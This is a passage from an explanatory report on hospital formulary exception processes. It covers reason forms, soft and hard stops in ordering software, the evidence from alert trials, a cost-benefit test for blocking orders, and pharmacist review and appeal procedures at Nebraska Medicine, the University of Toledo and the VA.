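A short reason form for formulary exceptions can avoid most of these faults. In the hypothetical example below, the physician has filled one in for the woman who takes levothyroxine capsules.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order (the software fills this in) | Levothyroxine capsule, 100 micrograms daily. Formulary rule: tablets only |
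| Main reason (choose one) | Formulary drug has already failed |
| Alternative considered, and why it is unsuitable | Tablets for two years. Thyroid levels stayed unstable despite dose changes |
| Source of this information | Patient's account. Clinic letter on its way |
| When the patient needs the drug | Tomorrow morning. She has brought five days' supply |
| How long the exception should last | This admission |
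| Person to contact | Admitting physician, with name and phone number |

The software fills in the order because it already has the drug, the dose and the rule. Copying them out would waste the physician's time and introduce errors. Including the rule also helps the reviewer notice if the software has applied the wrong one.

For the **main reason**, the menu might offer a failed formulary drug, an allergy or intolerance, no suitable formulary drug or dosage form, a stable home treatment, the patient's request, and "none of these". The patient's request is on the list because the physicians in Qatar described it so often. Including it lets the physician answer honestly and the pharmacist offer to help explain the formulary drug to the patient, but the hospital does not have to grant the exception.

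The **alternative considered** entry addresses the most common fault in Her's study, the failure to try a formulary drug first. The physician writes a sentence here because "failed" could mean anything from one missed dose to two years of unstable results. She can also explain why a trial would be unsafe, so that she isn't pushed into conducting one just to complete the form.

The field for the source of the information lets the physician act on what she has without overstating it. The patient may be right about the tablets, but something she took with them may have interfered with their absorption. The pharmacist can approve a short supply now and review the letter when it arrives. Without this field, a patient's recollection would look as certain as a specialist's documented finding.

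The pharmacist can use the entry for **when the patient needs the drug** to judge how quickly to answer. The woman brought enough capsules for five days, so she need not miss a dose while the pharmacy obtains more, provided the pharmacist can verify them and hospital policy allows their use. If she had brought none, the physician and pharmacist would need an interim plan.

Stating **how long the exception should last** keeps a decision made for one stay from becoming permanent by accident. For this woman, "this admission" covers only the hospital's special supply, since she will continue the capsules at home. The discharging physician should be able to see that, because patients at Yale often went home on a substitute for no clear reason.

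The **person to contact** should be someone who can explain the decision, and this may not be the person who entered the order. A resident may enter an order on a specialist's advice and be unable to explain it when the pharmacist calls. Prescribers in Wright's data placed responsibility elsewhere 52,886 times, with reasons such as "defer to primary physician" and "spoke with transplant service". With a name and phone number, the pharmacist can reach the right person before the first dose is due.

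## How firmly the software should block an order

A completed reason form still leaves open whether the order should go ahead before anyone has read the form. The ordering software could send the order for the levothyroxine capsule straight to the pharmacy, or hold it until a pharmacist agrees. A delay would do the woman little harm because she has five days' supply in her bag, but it could seriously harm a patient waiting for the first dose of an antibiotic.

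### Five degrees of resistance

| Degree | What the prescriber sees | What she must do to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | A label beside the order, such as "nonformulary" | Nothing |
| Dismissible warning | A box that interrupts the order | Click once |
| Warning that demands a reason | A box with a menu or a text field | Choose or type a reason |
| Block with release | A refusal and a way to reach a reviewer | Persuade someone else to release the order |
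| Absolute block | A refusal | She cannot, and must order something else |

Both kinds of warning are soft stops, and both kinds of block are hard stops. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. In practice the degrees of firmness overlap. A warning that requires three paragraphs of explanation is technically a soft stop, but a resident at 3 a.m. may find it harder to get past than a block that a pharmacist can lift over the phone in a minute.

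Hospitals constantly use the weaker degrees of blocking because each warning takes clinicians so little time. About 6% to 8% of clinicians' orders set off an alert, according to the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2020). *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where inpatient clinicians received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month, which took them about 71 hours in total. That is just under five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough time to reconsider a treatment.

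### When prescribers can leave the tool unopened

Some tools restrict prescribers even less than a passive notice does, because prescribers have to look up the advice themselves. In 2023 the public health service for rural Western Australia introduced Antimicrobial Pathways, which guides clinicians through the choice of an antibiotic. After a pilot in 2022, the service planned to install it at more than 100 sites, according to Digital Health CRC, an Australian research centre that took part in the evaluation.

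*Evaluation of the Western Australia Country Health Service’s Anti-Microbial Stewardship decision support*, Digital Health CRC's summary of an evaluation that ended in March 2026, reports that prescribing became more appropriate and followed guidelines more closely in the services that adopted the tool. But few services adopted it, and those were mostly small, remote sites. Nearly three-quarters of sites had little or no sustained use, according to a short blog article, *Digital Prescribing Tool Faces Hospital Adoption Hurdles* (Yesil, 2026). Digital Health CRC's summary agrees that uptake was limited but gives no number.

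WA Country Health Service's *Antimicrobial Stewardship Policy* requires the tool or an alternative to guide prescribing, and prescribers who depart from endorsed guidelines must record their reasons in the patient's notes. Clinicians at most sites evidently still managed without the tool. The improvement at the other sites is hard to interpret because the evaluation credits pharmacists and senior doctors who championed the tool. A hospital with such people might have improved its prescribing without new software.

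*Effectiveness and safety of electronically delivered prescribing feedback and decision support* reports a similar spread in a larger randomised trial, in which general practices could consult decision-support tools for respiratory infections. Clinicians viewed the tools in fewer than 1% of relevant consultations in the quarter of practices that used them least, and in 28% in the quarter that used them most. Antibiotic prescribing fell by 3.4% for each step up from one quarter to the next (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 6.5%). This is weak evidence that the tools worked. The raw rate was 84 prescriptions per 1,000 person-years in the practices that used the tools least and 116 in the second-highest quarter, so the downward trend must depend on how the researchers adjusted for differences between practices.

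Low uptake is a reason to show the advice on the order screen, which is a smaller step than blocking the order. The pneumonia prompts at HCA appeared automatically, and prescribing fell by more than a quarter even though physicians could dismiss them.

### Two trials of firmer alerts

Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania led two randomised trials, both published in 2010, that tested whether firmer alerts change what clinicians order. The milder intervention was a warning that required a response. It appeared when a clinician combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen, a pairing that can cause bleeding. The comparison group saw a commercial alert that needed no response. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the warnings that required a response, compared with 28% of the passive alerts. Chance could explain the difference,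 and there was no sign that requiring a response made clinicians more careful.

The stronger intervention concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. In Penn Medicine's account of the trial, Strom calls this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter". His team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either a "nearly hard stop" or the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. A clinician who met the block could either give up the order or certify, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs.

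The trial began in August 2006. Over the next six months, clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, and 342 alerts appeared. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of the 194 nearly hard stops (57.2%) and to 20 of the 148 alerts in the comparison group (13.5%).

In February 2007 the university's review board, which protects research subjects, ended the trial early after four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None were harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that leaving a comparison group without it would be unethical.

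If clinicians had responded to the nearly hard stops at the comparison group's rate, they would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111. By this rough estimate, the block stopped about 85 additional orders. It also delayed treatment for four patients, or about one delay for every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 combinations would have caused a bleed, but the trial did not measure bleeding. The trial also counted abandoning an antibiotic for at least ten minutes as a desired response, even if the patient needed the drug.

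Both trials tested drug interactions, where stopping a dangerous combination protects the patient it was ordered for. Stopping a nonformulary order usually saves money or preserves an antibiotic for later patients, but any delay still affects the current patient. A formulary block of the same strength would therefore often carry as much risk for less benefit.

The effect on behaviour probably carries over to formulary blocks, since an inconvenient way around a block should discourage prescribers whatever the block is for. The lesson about monitoring probably does too. Four delays among 194 alerts are easy to miss, and people noticed these because a board was watching the trial for harm. A hospital that introduces a formulary block outside a trial has no such board. Strom concluded that hospitals should test ordering software as they would a treatment, because it can have side effects. After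 the trial, the two hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call about the combination. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV.

### What the reviews add

Powers and colleagues reviewed research on whether hard stops in medical records improve health and care, and what unintended consequences they have. The review included hard stops unrelated to drugs. Hard stops improved outcomes in many of the studies and usually did better than soft stops in direct comparisons, although the two worked equally well at getting clinicians to renew orders for physical restraints. According to TechTarget's summary, clinicians in one study accepted the hard stop well, probably because it appeared so rarely. Hospitals may therefore be more likely to keep clinicians' goodwill if they block only one or two dangerous orders rather than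 every nonformulary drug.

Hard stops had unintended consequences, including delayed care, more frequent alerts, and clinicians avoiding the part of the software where the block appeared. Powers and colleagues still see an important role for hard stops, but they want hospitals to look diligently for harm and involve clinicians in the design. They argue that a system is more likely to cause errors if it hasn't been tested with users.

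The most useful recent review on formulary alerts is *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 69 studies. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Formulary alerts did so in eight of the nine studies where their effect could be judged separately, compared with five of ten for drug-interaction alerts. One plausible reason is that a formulary alert can offer an easy substitute, whereas an interaction alert may prompt the clinician to rethink the treatment.

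The score of eight out of nine makes the evidence look stronger than it is, however. Only one of the nine studies was a randomised trial, and its alerts reduced free-text prescribing, in which a clinician types an order instead of choosing from the software's list. Across the whole review, interruptive alerts improved prescribing in 88% of the before-and-after and time-series studies but in only 67% of the randomised trials, so weaker designs probably exaggerate the benefit. Most of the non-randomised studies did not account for seasonal changes in prescribing. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven of these found a benefit, and one found a rise in surgical infections, which its researchers considered within acceptable limits.

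No randomised trial in the review tested a passive notice as the intervention. All four studies of passive notices reported better prescribing, but their designs cannot rule out other causes. Good evidence on milder interventions is therefore scarce, but a hospital cannot assume that a passive notice will have no effect.

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for a US federal health agency, found moderately strong evidence that ordering software with drug alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. But studies of the benefits seldom measured the harms in the same setting, so the net effect is hard to estimate.

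### How prescribers get round a block

A prescriber who cannot override a block may still get the drug. She can pick a false indication from a menu, or type the order as free text, which the software may not be able to check for allergies or interactions. She can also ask a colleague from a permitted service to sign the order, or telephone the pharmacy. Otherwise, she may order a formulary drug that suits the patient less well.

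Some workarounds achieve what the committee wanted. If the intensive care team asks a haematologist to sign the order for tocilizumab, a cancer specialist has looked at the patient and the treatment is sound, although the record will name the wrong team as prescriber. Other workarounds defeat the rule or create a new danger, so a committee that sees nonformulary orders fall after a block should also check whether free-text orders, telephone orders or orders citing a permitted indication have risen.

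### A simple test for a hard stop

A short calculation shows when blocking is likely to do more good than harm. Suppose prescribers override a soft stop for a particular drug, and a share $q$ of those exceptions is unjustified. Let $b$ be the benefit of stopping one unjustified exception and $d$ the cost of blocking one justified exception. If the hospital blocks them all, the average gain per exception is $qb$ and the average loss is $(1-q)d$. Blocking pays only when

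$$qb > (1-q)d$$

which is the same as

$$\frac{b}{d} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

With the 17.2% of unjustified overrides found in Boston, the right-hand side is 0.828 divided by 0.172, or about 4.8. Stopping one unjustified order would have to be worth nearly five times as much as blocking one justified order costs. The ratio depends heavily on $q$:

| Share of exceptions that are unjustified | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
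|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 17.2% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

The test treats $b$ and $d$ as averages, which is risky when a few patients suffer most of the harm. It leaves out the time that prescribers and reviewers spend on each block. It also assumes that $q$ stays the same after the hospital introduces the block, but prescribers may stop placing doubtful orders, so that the block catches mostly justified ones. The Boston figure may be too high for this purpose, because reviewers there counted some overrides as inappropriate when the written reason was missing or vague. If only 10% of overrides were clinically inappropriate, the required ratio would rise to nine.

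A hospital can estimate $q$ before it blocks anything. The software can silently log the orders a proposed block would have stopped, and pharmacists can then review a sample of the charts. This also reveals coding faults before they can block an order.

Better targeting makes a block easier to justify. Suppose that 17 of 100 exceptions are unjustified, and that 50 of the 83 justified ones continue a drug the patient was taking at home. If the software identifies those 50 and lets them through, it blocks only the other 50, of which 17 are unjustified. The required ratio falls from 4.9 (83 to 17) to 1.9 (33 to 17), even though prescribers' behaviour hasn't changed.

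A fast release route lowers $d$. Suppose that denying a justified drug altogether costs 100 units of harm, while an hour's delay costs 2. With no release, the block needs a benefit of more than 481 units per unjustified order. Now suppose that a reviewer releases 95 of every 100 justified orders within the hour. The average cost of blocking a justified order becomes

$$0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 100 = 6.9$$

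and the required benefit falls to about 33 units. If the reviewer also mistakenly releases a fifth of the unjustified orders, the block has to gain about 42 units from each one it does stop.

In this example, most of the remaining harm comes from the 5% of justified orders that nobody releases. Halving these wrongful refusals would prevent about two and a half units of harm per justified order, compared with about one unit for halving the delay. The 5% includes orders for which the physician never requests a release because she expects a long argument, so a hospital that measures only how quickly its reviewers answer will miss part of the harm.

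### The test applied to three drugs

Suppose a nonformulary drug costs $3,000 more per course than an alternative that works equally well for almost everyone. If 17.2% of exceptions are unjustified, a block is worthwhile when the average cost of obstructing a justified order, including patient harm and staff time, is below about $620. If the illness can wait, a pharmacist who releases justified orders the same day could probably keep the cost below that limit. An absolute block would be much harder to defend, because patients with a justified exception are the ones for whom the alternative is not as good.

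If the unlisted drug costs only $20 more, the limit falls to about $4, which would not pay for the pharmacist's phone call. The levothyroxine capsule may well be such a case. Unless capsules cost the hospital far more than tablets, the software should have shown the physician a warning that offered the tablet and asked for a reason, then accepted her order when she gave one.

The answer differs for a restricted antibiotic ordered for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even if physicians overuse the drug. Suppose that 80% of such orders are unnecessary. A block would then be justified if the benefit of stopping an unnecessary order were at least a quarter of the harm of delaying a necessary one. But a delayed first dose can contribute to a patient's death, while a few needless doses add a little to the hospital's resistance problem, so it is hard to see how the benefit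 could reach even that threshold. Releasing the drug within an hour would not justify the block either, because the harm comes from that hour's delay. Two of the four delays in Philadelphia involved an antibiotic, even though clinicians there had a way past the block.

The balance changes after two or three days. By then the laboratory may have identified the germ, the patient's condition is usually clearer, and each further day of unnecessary treatment adds to the risk of resistance. The software could let the first doses through with a soft stop and require approval to continue on the third day. A single "restricted" label on the formulary cannot show that the rule for a drug changes during treatment.

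The case for an absolute block is strongest for drugs that are dangerous outside a monitored unit. Neuromuscular blockers, for example, stop a patient's breathing, so a patient who receives one on an ordinary ward without a ventilator can die within minutes. A routine order for one on such a ward is almost certainly a mistake. If 95% of these orders are mistakes, a block stops 19 mistakes for every proper order it obstructs. The block is then justified if obstructing a proper order does less than 19 times the harm that stopping a mistake prevents, and stopping one of these mistakes may save a life.

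The exception is a ward patient who can no longer breathe adequately and needs a breathing tube at once. The emergency team may have to paralyse the patient to insert the tube, so they must be able to get the paralysing drug without going through the order screen. If they can, the software can block routine orders without allowing any override.

The software also needs the patient's current location. If a man moves to intensive care at 2 a.m. and the record still lists him on the ward at 2.20, the block will stop an appropriate order in the one unit equipped to carry it out. In the calculation, $q$ must describe the orders the software actually stops, including those it stops because its information is out of date. A hospital whose bed records lag by half an hour should let intensive care staff correct the patient's location from the order screen before it makes the block absolute.

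## Pharmacist review, escalation and appeal

After most formulary blocks, a pharmacist reads the prescriber's reasons and either releases or refuses the order. Nebraska Medicine and the University of Toledo have published their procedures for making and challenging this decision. Nebraska last reviewed its policy in June 2021. Toledo's took effect in June 2023 and was due for review in June 2026. Neither hospital appears to have published a newer version. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's prescribing guidance page, *Protected Antimicrobials*, still cited the Nebraska policy by number in May 2026.

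### From the first refusal to the last appeal

At Nebraska Medicine, a prescriber who wants an unlisted drug selects "non-formulary medication" on the order screen and gives a justification. A pharmacist has 24 hours to compare the justification with the criteria listed on the order. If the pharmacist accepts the justification, the pharmacy obtains the smallest suitable quantity of the drug. If not, the pharmacist recommends alternatives to the prescriber, such as a formulary drug, and discontinues the order.

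Either of them can then ask a pharmacy manager to look at the case. If that fails, the prescriber can request a review by the chair of the committee's formulary subcommittee or another physician assigned to stand in. The review must happen within 48 hours of the pharmacy receiving the order. Because the limit is counted from the order, not the refusal, a prescriber who is refused at the end of the first day has one day left to go through the manager and get the physician's decision. Obtaining the drug can take up to 72 hours from the order, or longer if there is a physician review.

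At the University of Toledo, the pharmacist first tells the prescriber what the formulary offers instead. If a resident still wants the unlisted drug, the pharmacist calls the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. A clinical pharmacist then reviews the request within one business day. If the drug is safer and more effective for that patient and costs under $100 for the inpatient course, the pharmacy orders it for delivery on the next business day.

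Other requests go to the pharmacy director or the attending physician for discussion. If they can't reach a decision, the appeal goes to the first available of the chief medical officer, the chair of the pharmacy and therapeutics committee and the chief of staff, in that order. The committee may also put the drug on its agenda within 90 days.

If Toledo's quick test is read literally, a drug that works better but is just as safe fails it, whatever the drug costs. The levothyroxine capsule might therefore need the director's attention even if it cost only $20 more than the tablet. A sympathetic pharmacist could argue that unstable hormone levels are a safety problem, so the outcome could depend on which pharmacist was on duty.

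Toledo treats restricted drugs differently from unlisted ones. When a patient doesn't meet the criteria for a restricted drug, the attending physician can appeal to a clinical pharmacist or the pharmacy director, and then to the same three senior physicians. The attending can also contest a rule that limits a drug to outpatients. But there is no appeal when a drug is reserved for a particular service, or for areas of the hospital with trained staff and suitable monitoring.

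Refusing appeals over location is easy to defend for a drug that paralyses the muscles, but harder for a drug reserved for a particular service. The prescriber must obtain a consultation or another approved review from that service. This provides some human judgement, but she cannot appeal if the consultant is wrong. Under such a rule, the critical-care physician who wanted tocilizumab would need haematology's agreement and could not ask anyone else to reconsider a refusal.

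Patients with rare diseases may also have to go through the slower process. If a clinician orders a formulary drug for an unlicensed use that isn't generally accepted, a pharmacist, together with a second clinical pharmacist or a manager, may require the request to be treated as nonformulary.

### One order on a Friday evening

Suppose the woman who takes levothyroxine capsules reaches the ward on a Friday, and her physician orders them at 6 p.m. The table gives the latest time for each step, with hours counted from the order. For Toledo, business days are assumed to run from Monday to Friday and end at 5 p.m., since the policy doesn't define them.

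| Step | Nebraska Medicine | University of Toledo |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's review | Saturday, 6 p.m. (24 hours) | Monday, 5 p.m. (71 hours) |
| Capsules arrive if the pharmacist agrees | Monday, 6 p.m. (72 hours) | Tuesday, 5 p.m. (95 hours) |
| Senior physician's decision if the pharmacist refuses | Sunday, 6 p.m. (48 hours) | No limit |
| Capsules arrive after a successful appeal | No limit, but Tuesday, 6 p.m. (96 hours) if supply takes 48 hours | No limit, but Wednesday, 5 p.m. (119 hours) if the decision comes on Tuesday and delivery the next day |

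Toledo's extra delay comes from the weekend, because its wait follows office hours regardless of when a patient needs the drug. If the physician had ordered the capsules at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, they would be due by 5 p.m. on Thursday at Toledo (56 hours) and by 9 a.m. on Friday at Nebraska (72 hours).

Staff may often work faster than these limits. Toledo's policy describes the pharmacist's review as "immediate" and also sets a deadline of one business day, so a pharmacist who did the review on Friday night might get the capsules delivered on Monday. According to the policy, obtaining an unlisted drug normally takes up to 48 business hours and can take longer. Neither hospital's policy gives figures for how long patients wait.

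### Supplying the patient in the meantime

The woman brought enough capsules for five days. If she has taken Friday's dose, they will last through Wednesday morning, just long enough to cover even Toledo's disputed case. Whether she may take them depends on the hospital.

The University of Toledo Medical Center's *Home Medications* (2002), which the hospital was revising in May 2026, allows patients to use their own drugs if a clinician writes a proper order, which "Patient may take own med" is not. A nurse takes the drug to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks its identity, dose, form and appearance. The patient can't take a drug that the pharmacist can't verify. Capsules in a labelled bottle should pass, but loose ones in a weekly pill box might not. The pharmacist has to check them before Saturday's dose.

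Nebraska Medicine prefers to supply the drug itself. It allows home supplies when a delay would cause harm or treatment failure, when the drug is a specialty medication, or when the pharmacy cannot dispense less than a month's worth. On a strict reading, the woman might not qualify, because levothyroxine leaves the body slowly and a few missed doses would probably do her little harm. The hospital could then spend three days obtaining capsules she already had with her.

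A patient with epilepsy would have a much stronger claim to use a home supply, because missing doses could cause a seizure. But permission to use his own tablets would not help if he arrived by ambulance without them, and the policies are weakest for patients like him. The University of Toledo lets pharmacists dispense a restricted drug before checking its criteria if waiting would cause immediate harm. It states no equivalent exception for nonformulary drugs, and a pharmacist cannot dispense a drug the hospital does not have. A hospital needs a way to borrow urgent drugs from another pharmacy, or at least a physician who will choose a safe substitute that night.

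Pharmacists can also stop a home drug for reasons unrelated to the formulary. Under the University of Toledo Medical Center's *Non-essential Medications* (2020), pharmacists discontinue orders for home drugs that a patient doesn't need during a short stay. This may be sensible for a vitamin, but the prescriber should be able to tell whether the pharmacist refused the drug or only judged that it could wait.

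### Antibiotics before approval

Antibiotics need a different arrangement because the first dose may be urgent. At the University of Nebraska Medical Center, an infectious disease service must approve orders for unlisted and protected antimicrobials unless the patient meets set criteria, and the ordering physician has to contact the service. If the pharmacist can't tell whether an order meets the criteria or has approval, the pharmacist keeps it active for 24 hours and asks the team to seek approval.

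This means the first dose doesn't have to wait for the telephone call, at least for drugs the pharmacy stocks. If the physician ordered daptomycin at 6 p.m. on Friday, the patient could start treatment that evening while the team contacted the specialists. Some uses, including daptomycin for its licensed indications, need no call. The main exception is cytomegalovirus immune globulin, an antibody product for a viral infection, which the pharmacy dispenses only with approval or when the order comes from an approved transplant order set.

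The arrangement moves the risk to the following day, because the order stops after 24 hours but the team only has to *start* the approval process within that time. A team that called at 5 p.m. on Saturday might still be waiting for an answer when the order lapsed at 6 p.m. Renewing the order for a few hours while the specialists decide would prevent this.

There is little evidence about the delay. The Nebraska guidance describes a workable design but does not report when patients received their first doses, so its benefit is unmeasured. The earlier result for online approval of ceftriaxone and cefotaxime concerns appropriate use, not waiting time. The clearest warning is still the two delayed antibiotics in the Philadelphia trial. A hospital that requires approval before the first dose, by telephone or on a screen, should therefore measure the time from order to administration, with separate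 figures for nights and weekends.

### How long veterans wait

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans under one national formulary, has tried for more than 20 years to complete this kind of review promptly. Its rules cover many prescriptions for patients living at home, so a late answer often delays the start of treatment rather than causing a missed dose on a ward.

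In 2001, *VA Health Care*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticised weaknesses in VA's process for approving unlisted drugs. VA then required its medical centres to decide requests for these drugs within 96 hours. GAO's *VA Drug Formulary* (2010) found that VA could not tell how many decisions missed that limit, because it collected only average times.

Auditors had usable data for 13 of VA's 21 regions. In seven of those, at least one medical centre's average wait exceeded the 96-hour limit in some quarter of 2009, and the longest average was 240 hours. No region's overall average exceeded the limit. Since VA's head office monitored the regional figures, it could miss a slow centre if others in its region were fast.

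Appeals had no time limit. At one medical centre, an appeal went to a pharmacy supervisor, then the chief of medicine and finally the chief of staff. Another sent non-urgent appeals to its pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which could take a month or more because appeals had to wait for a meeting. Only one region collected and analysed data on appeals.

The VA inspector general's *Ineffective Oversight of Community Care Providers’ Special-Authorization Drug Prescribing Increased Pharmacy Workload* (2024) audited prescriptions that outside physicians wrote for veterans at VA's expense. About 97,200 were for drugs that needed justification. An estimated 40% of these took longer than four days to approve, with an average of about 11 days, but VA's dashboard showed only about 5% as late.

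Part of the gap arose because many pharmacists entered the date they received the justification instead of the date they received the prescription. The days they spent chasing a missing form therefore weren't counted, even though the patient was waiting. The dashboard also left out formulary drugs that needed prior authorisation, so the 5% and 40% figures cover slightly different prescriptions.

Software caused much of this waiting. About 99% of the prescriptions arrived without the justification because the outside physicians' ordering system could not warn them that a drug was off the formulary or carry an attachment. They had to check a website and send a separate fax, and fewer than 2% had completed the training on how to do it. A justification form inside the order would have spared the pharmacists most of the work of following up.

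Some patients waited for this review, yet it did not always serve its purpose. VA OIG estimated that in one year VA dispensed about $45.3 million worth of these drugs without evidence of proper justification.

VA has also tried using order templates to avoid the queue. According to GAO, the templates ask the prescriber about a drug's criteria and submit the order automatically if the answers meet them. This frees pharmacists for harder cases, but it relies on prescribers answering honestly, and not every medical centre had staff who could build the templates.

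### How often the answer is yes

Approval rates vary so widely that they mean little unless we know who made the requests. A centralised VA pharmacy team approved 46.2% of the requests it received from outside physicians, and coordinating each patient's care took an average of eight days. Many of those physicians may not have known VA's formulary, and a refusal could simply mean that the patient got a suitable drug from it instead.

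Australian public hospitals use individual approvals for similar purposes. WA Health's *Individual Patient Approval Guideline for the WA Individual Patient Approval System* defines them as permission for a prescriber to start one patient on a drug that is off Western Australia's formulary, or to use a listed drug outside its criteria for that patient. A hospital's drug committee or an equivalent authority decides on each application, which must include the clinical need, supporting evidence or expert advice, and the predicted cost.

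In New South Wales, NSW Health (2022) requires every public hospital to have such a process. The state's formulary rules cover drugs that a hospital starts. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *NSW Medicines Formulary Committee Process* leaves medicines that patients were using before admission to local committees. This would help a patient like the woman with the capsules, because nobody would have to treat her long-standing drug as a new request to the state.

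In 2015, a large public hospital in Adelaide, South Australia, received 87 applications to give individual patients unlisted drugs costing more than A$5,000 a year. It approved all but one, at a total cost of about A$1.34 million. The applications covered 56 indications. This is a good argument for individual review, since a committee could hardly write a rule for each one in advance.

An approval rate of 99% could mean that the review is a formality. It could also mean that physicians submit only their strongest cases because they don't want to assemble the evidence for the others. A hospital with such a high rate should count the requests that prescribers start and abandon, and check whether patients have to wait for approval.

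Delays can affect treatment even when nearly all requests succeed. *Access to innovative therapies in pediatric oncology* reports on requests for new cancer drugs for children across Canada. The success rate was 94%, and the median time to approval was four days, but 14% of requests took more than four weeks. Treatment was late in 37 cases, and the delay changed the treatment plan for 18 patients. Drug companies supplied the drug on compassionate grounds in about half of all cases, so these were not hospital formulary requests, and a hospital's own committee should be quicker. Even so, a hospital that monitored only the median time to approval could miss delays like these.

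None of these figures compare the health of patients whose requests succeeded with that of similar patients whose requests failed, so they can show that a process is slow but not whether its refusals were right.

### What the prescriber has to prove

At both Nebraska Medicine and the University of Toledo, the prescriber has to justify departing from the formulary. Nebraska Medicine approves an unlisted drug only if the prescriber and the reviewers are all satisfied that there is no appropriate formulary alternative and that staff can give the drug safely. At Toledo, a request for a drug that is only as good as the formulary choice goes to the director.

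This is reasonable for a new treatment, because the committee has already compared the drugs for most patients and the prescriber knows what is different about this one. It is less reasonable for a drug that the patient was taking successfully before admission. Stopping that drug is also a change of treatment, so there is a good case for asking the reviewer to explain why it is safe.

In Southern Health's *Non Formulary Medication Orders Algorithm*, a flowchart from a Canadian health region, the pharmacist reviewing a drug started in hospital first offers any suitable formulary alternative and considers whether the indication and dose are appropriate. If the drug costs more than $500 a day or $3,000 a course, a second prescriber must confirm the order, but spoken confirmation is enough. Members of the pharmacy and therapeutics committee settle conflicts.

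A second prescriber is easier to find on a Friday night than a pharmacy director, but a friendly colleague may agree without looking closely. That risk seems worth taking for an expensive drug that the patient needs before Monday, provided the committee reviews the case afterwards.

### Who hears the appeal

At Nebraska Medicine, the final reviewer is normally the chair of the subcommittee that oversees the formulary. At the University of Toledo Medical Center, one of the three appeal judges chairs the pharmacy and therapeutics committee. Another is the chief of staff, who receives the committee's reports under the center's *Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee* (2001) and may assign it other duties. The third, the chief medical officer, comes first in the order and looks the most independent, but an administrator may have a budget to protect.

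VA medical centres also differed in who reviewed appeals. *Variation in Formulary Management Practices Within the Department of Veterans Affairs* (Radomski, Good and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2011 survey of pharmacists and physicians on the centres' formulary committees. Pharmacists reviewed requests first at 97% of the 107 centres in the analysis. Appeals went to the committee or a designated clinician at 49% of centres, to the chief or assistant chief of staff at 49%, and to the chief or assistant chief of pharmacy at 22%. Some centres used more than one of these.

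A chair who helped write a rule knows the evidence behind it and, when judging an appeal, may recognise at once that nobody intended the rule to apply to this patient. But the chair may be reluctant to admit a fault in the rule, or may worry that one exception will lead to others. Appeals are usually about whether a sound rule fits an unusual patient, and a specialist in the patient's disease can often judge that better. The chair could advise on the rule while someone else decides the case. This suggestion rests on a judgement about fairness, and the VA survey did not test whether any kind of judge made better decisions.

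An approval also needs some protection from being overturned. SHPA, the society of Australian hospital pharmacists, commented on a draft New South Wales policy that appeared to let the state committee reject a request that a local committee had approved. Unless the state committee could act within hours, a physician who had won her appeal would not know whether she could start treatment.

### Few appeals, and several possible reasons

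Respondents at 89% of the VA centres told Radomski and colleagues that prescribers appealed only 1% to 9% of refusals. Most refusals may have been persuasive or come with a good alternative, or prescribers may have thought an appeal was not worth the trouble.

The survey gives some support to the last explanation. A quarter of physicians agreed that prescribers had to jump through too many hoops to get an unlisted drug, compared with 5% of pharmacy chiefs and 3% of staff pharmacists. Nearly half the pharmacists, but only 12% of physicians, thought prescribers ordered too many such drugs. These physicians sat on the formulary committees and so had more sympathy with the process than most. Colleagues who encountered the process only when it blocked an order might well have been more critical. Of the physicians surveyed, 85% agreed that the process controlled costs effectively, and 75% that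 it ensured good care and safe use. Only about half of those invited took part.

Disagreement is much more common where it takes less effort. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study at a specialist hospital, pharmacists disapproved 220 prescriptions. Physicians rejected that advice for 60 of them (27%), and 58 of those went ahead. Of the 160 prescriptions for which physicians accepted the advice, 137 did not go ahead. The comparison with VA is loose because the pharmacists checked for faulty prescriptions in general, not only for formulary status. Still, it suggests that a low appeal rate can reflect the effort of appealing as much as agreement with the refusal.

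In the same study, 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to a pharmacist (21%) timed out before the pharmacist made a decision. A quarter of these were never issued, although no pharmacist had disapproved them. Some physicians may have noticed a mistake while waiting, and others may have given up.

### Junior doctors and reasons for refusal

Residents often cover hospital wards on Friday nights, but hospitals differ on whether they can appeal. Nebraska Medicine lets the "ordering prescriber" request a physician review, a term that would include residents. The University of Toledo allows only attending physicians to appeal on restricted drugs, and for unlisted drugs it involves the attending before the formal review.

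Involving the attending filters out weak requests and spares the resident from arguing alone with a senior colleague, but it delays the appeal if the attending is asleep or operating. A resident who has just taken the patient's history may be the only person who knows why the tablets failed. She may also have a legal duty to protest a refusal that endangers the patient, so it makes little sense to bar her from starting the appeal. The attending can join before the final decision.

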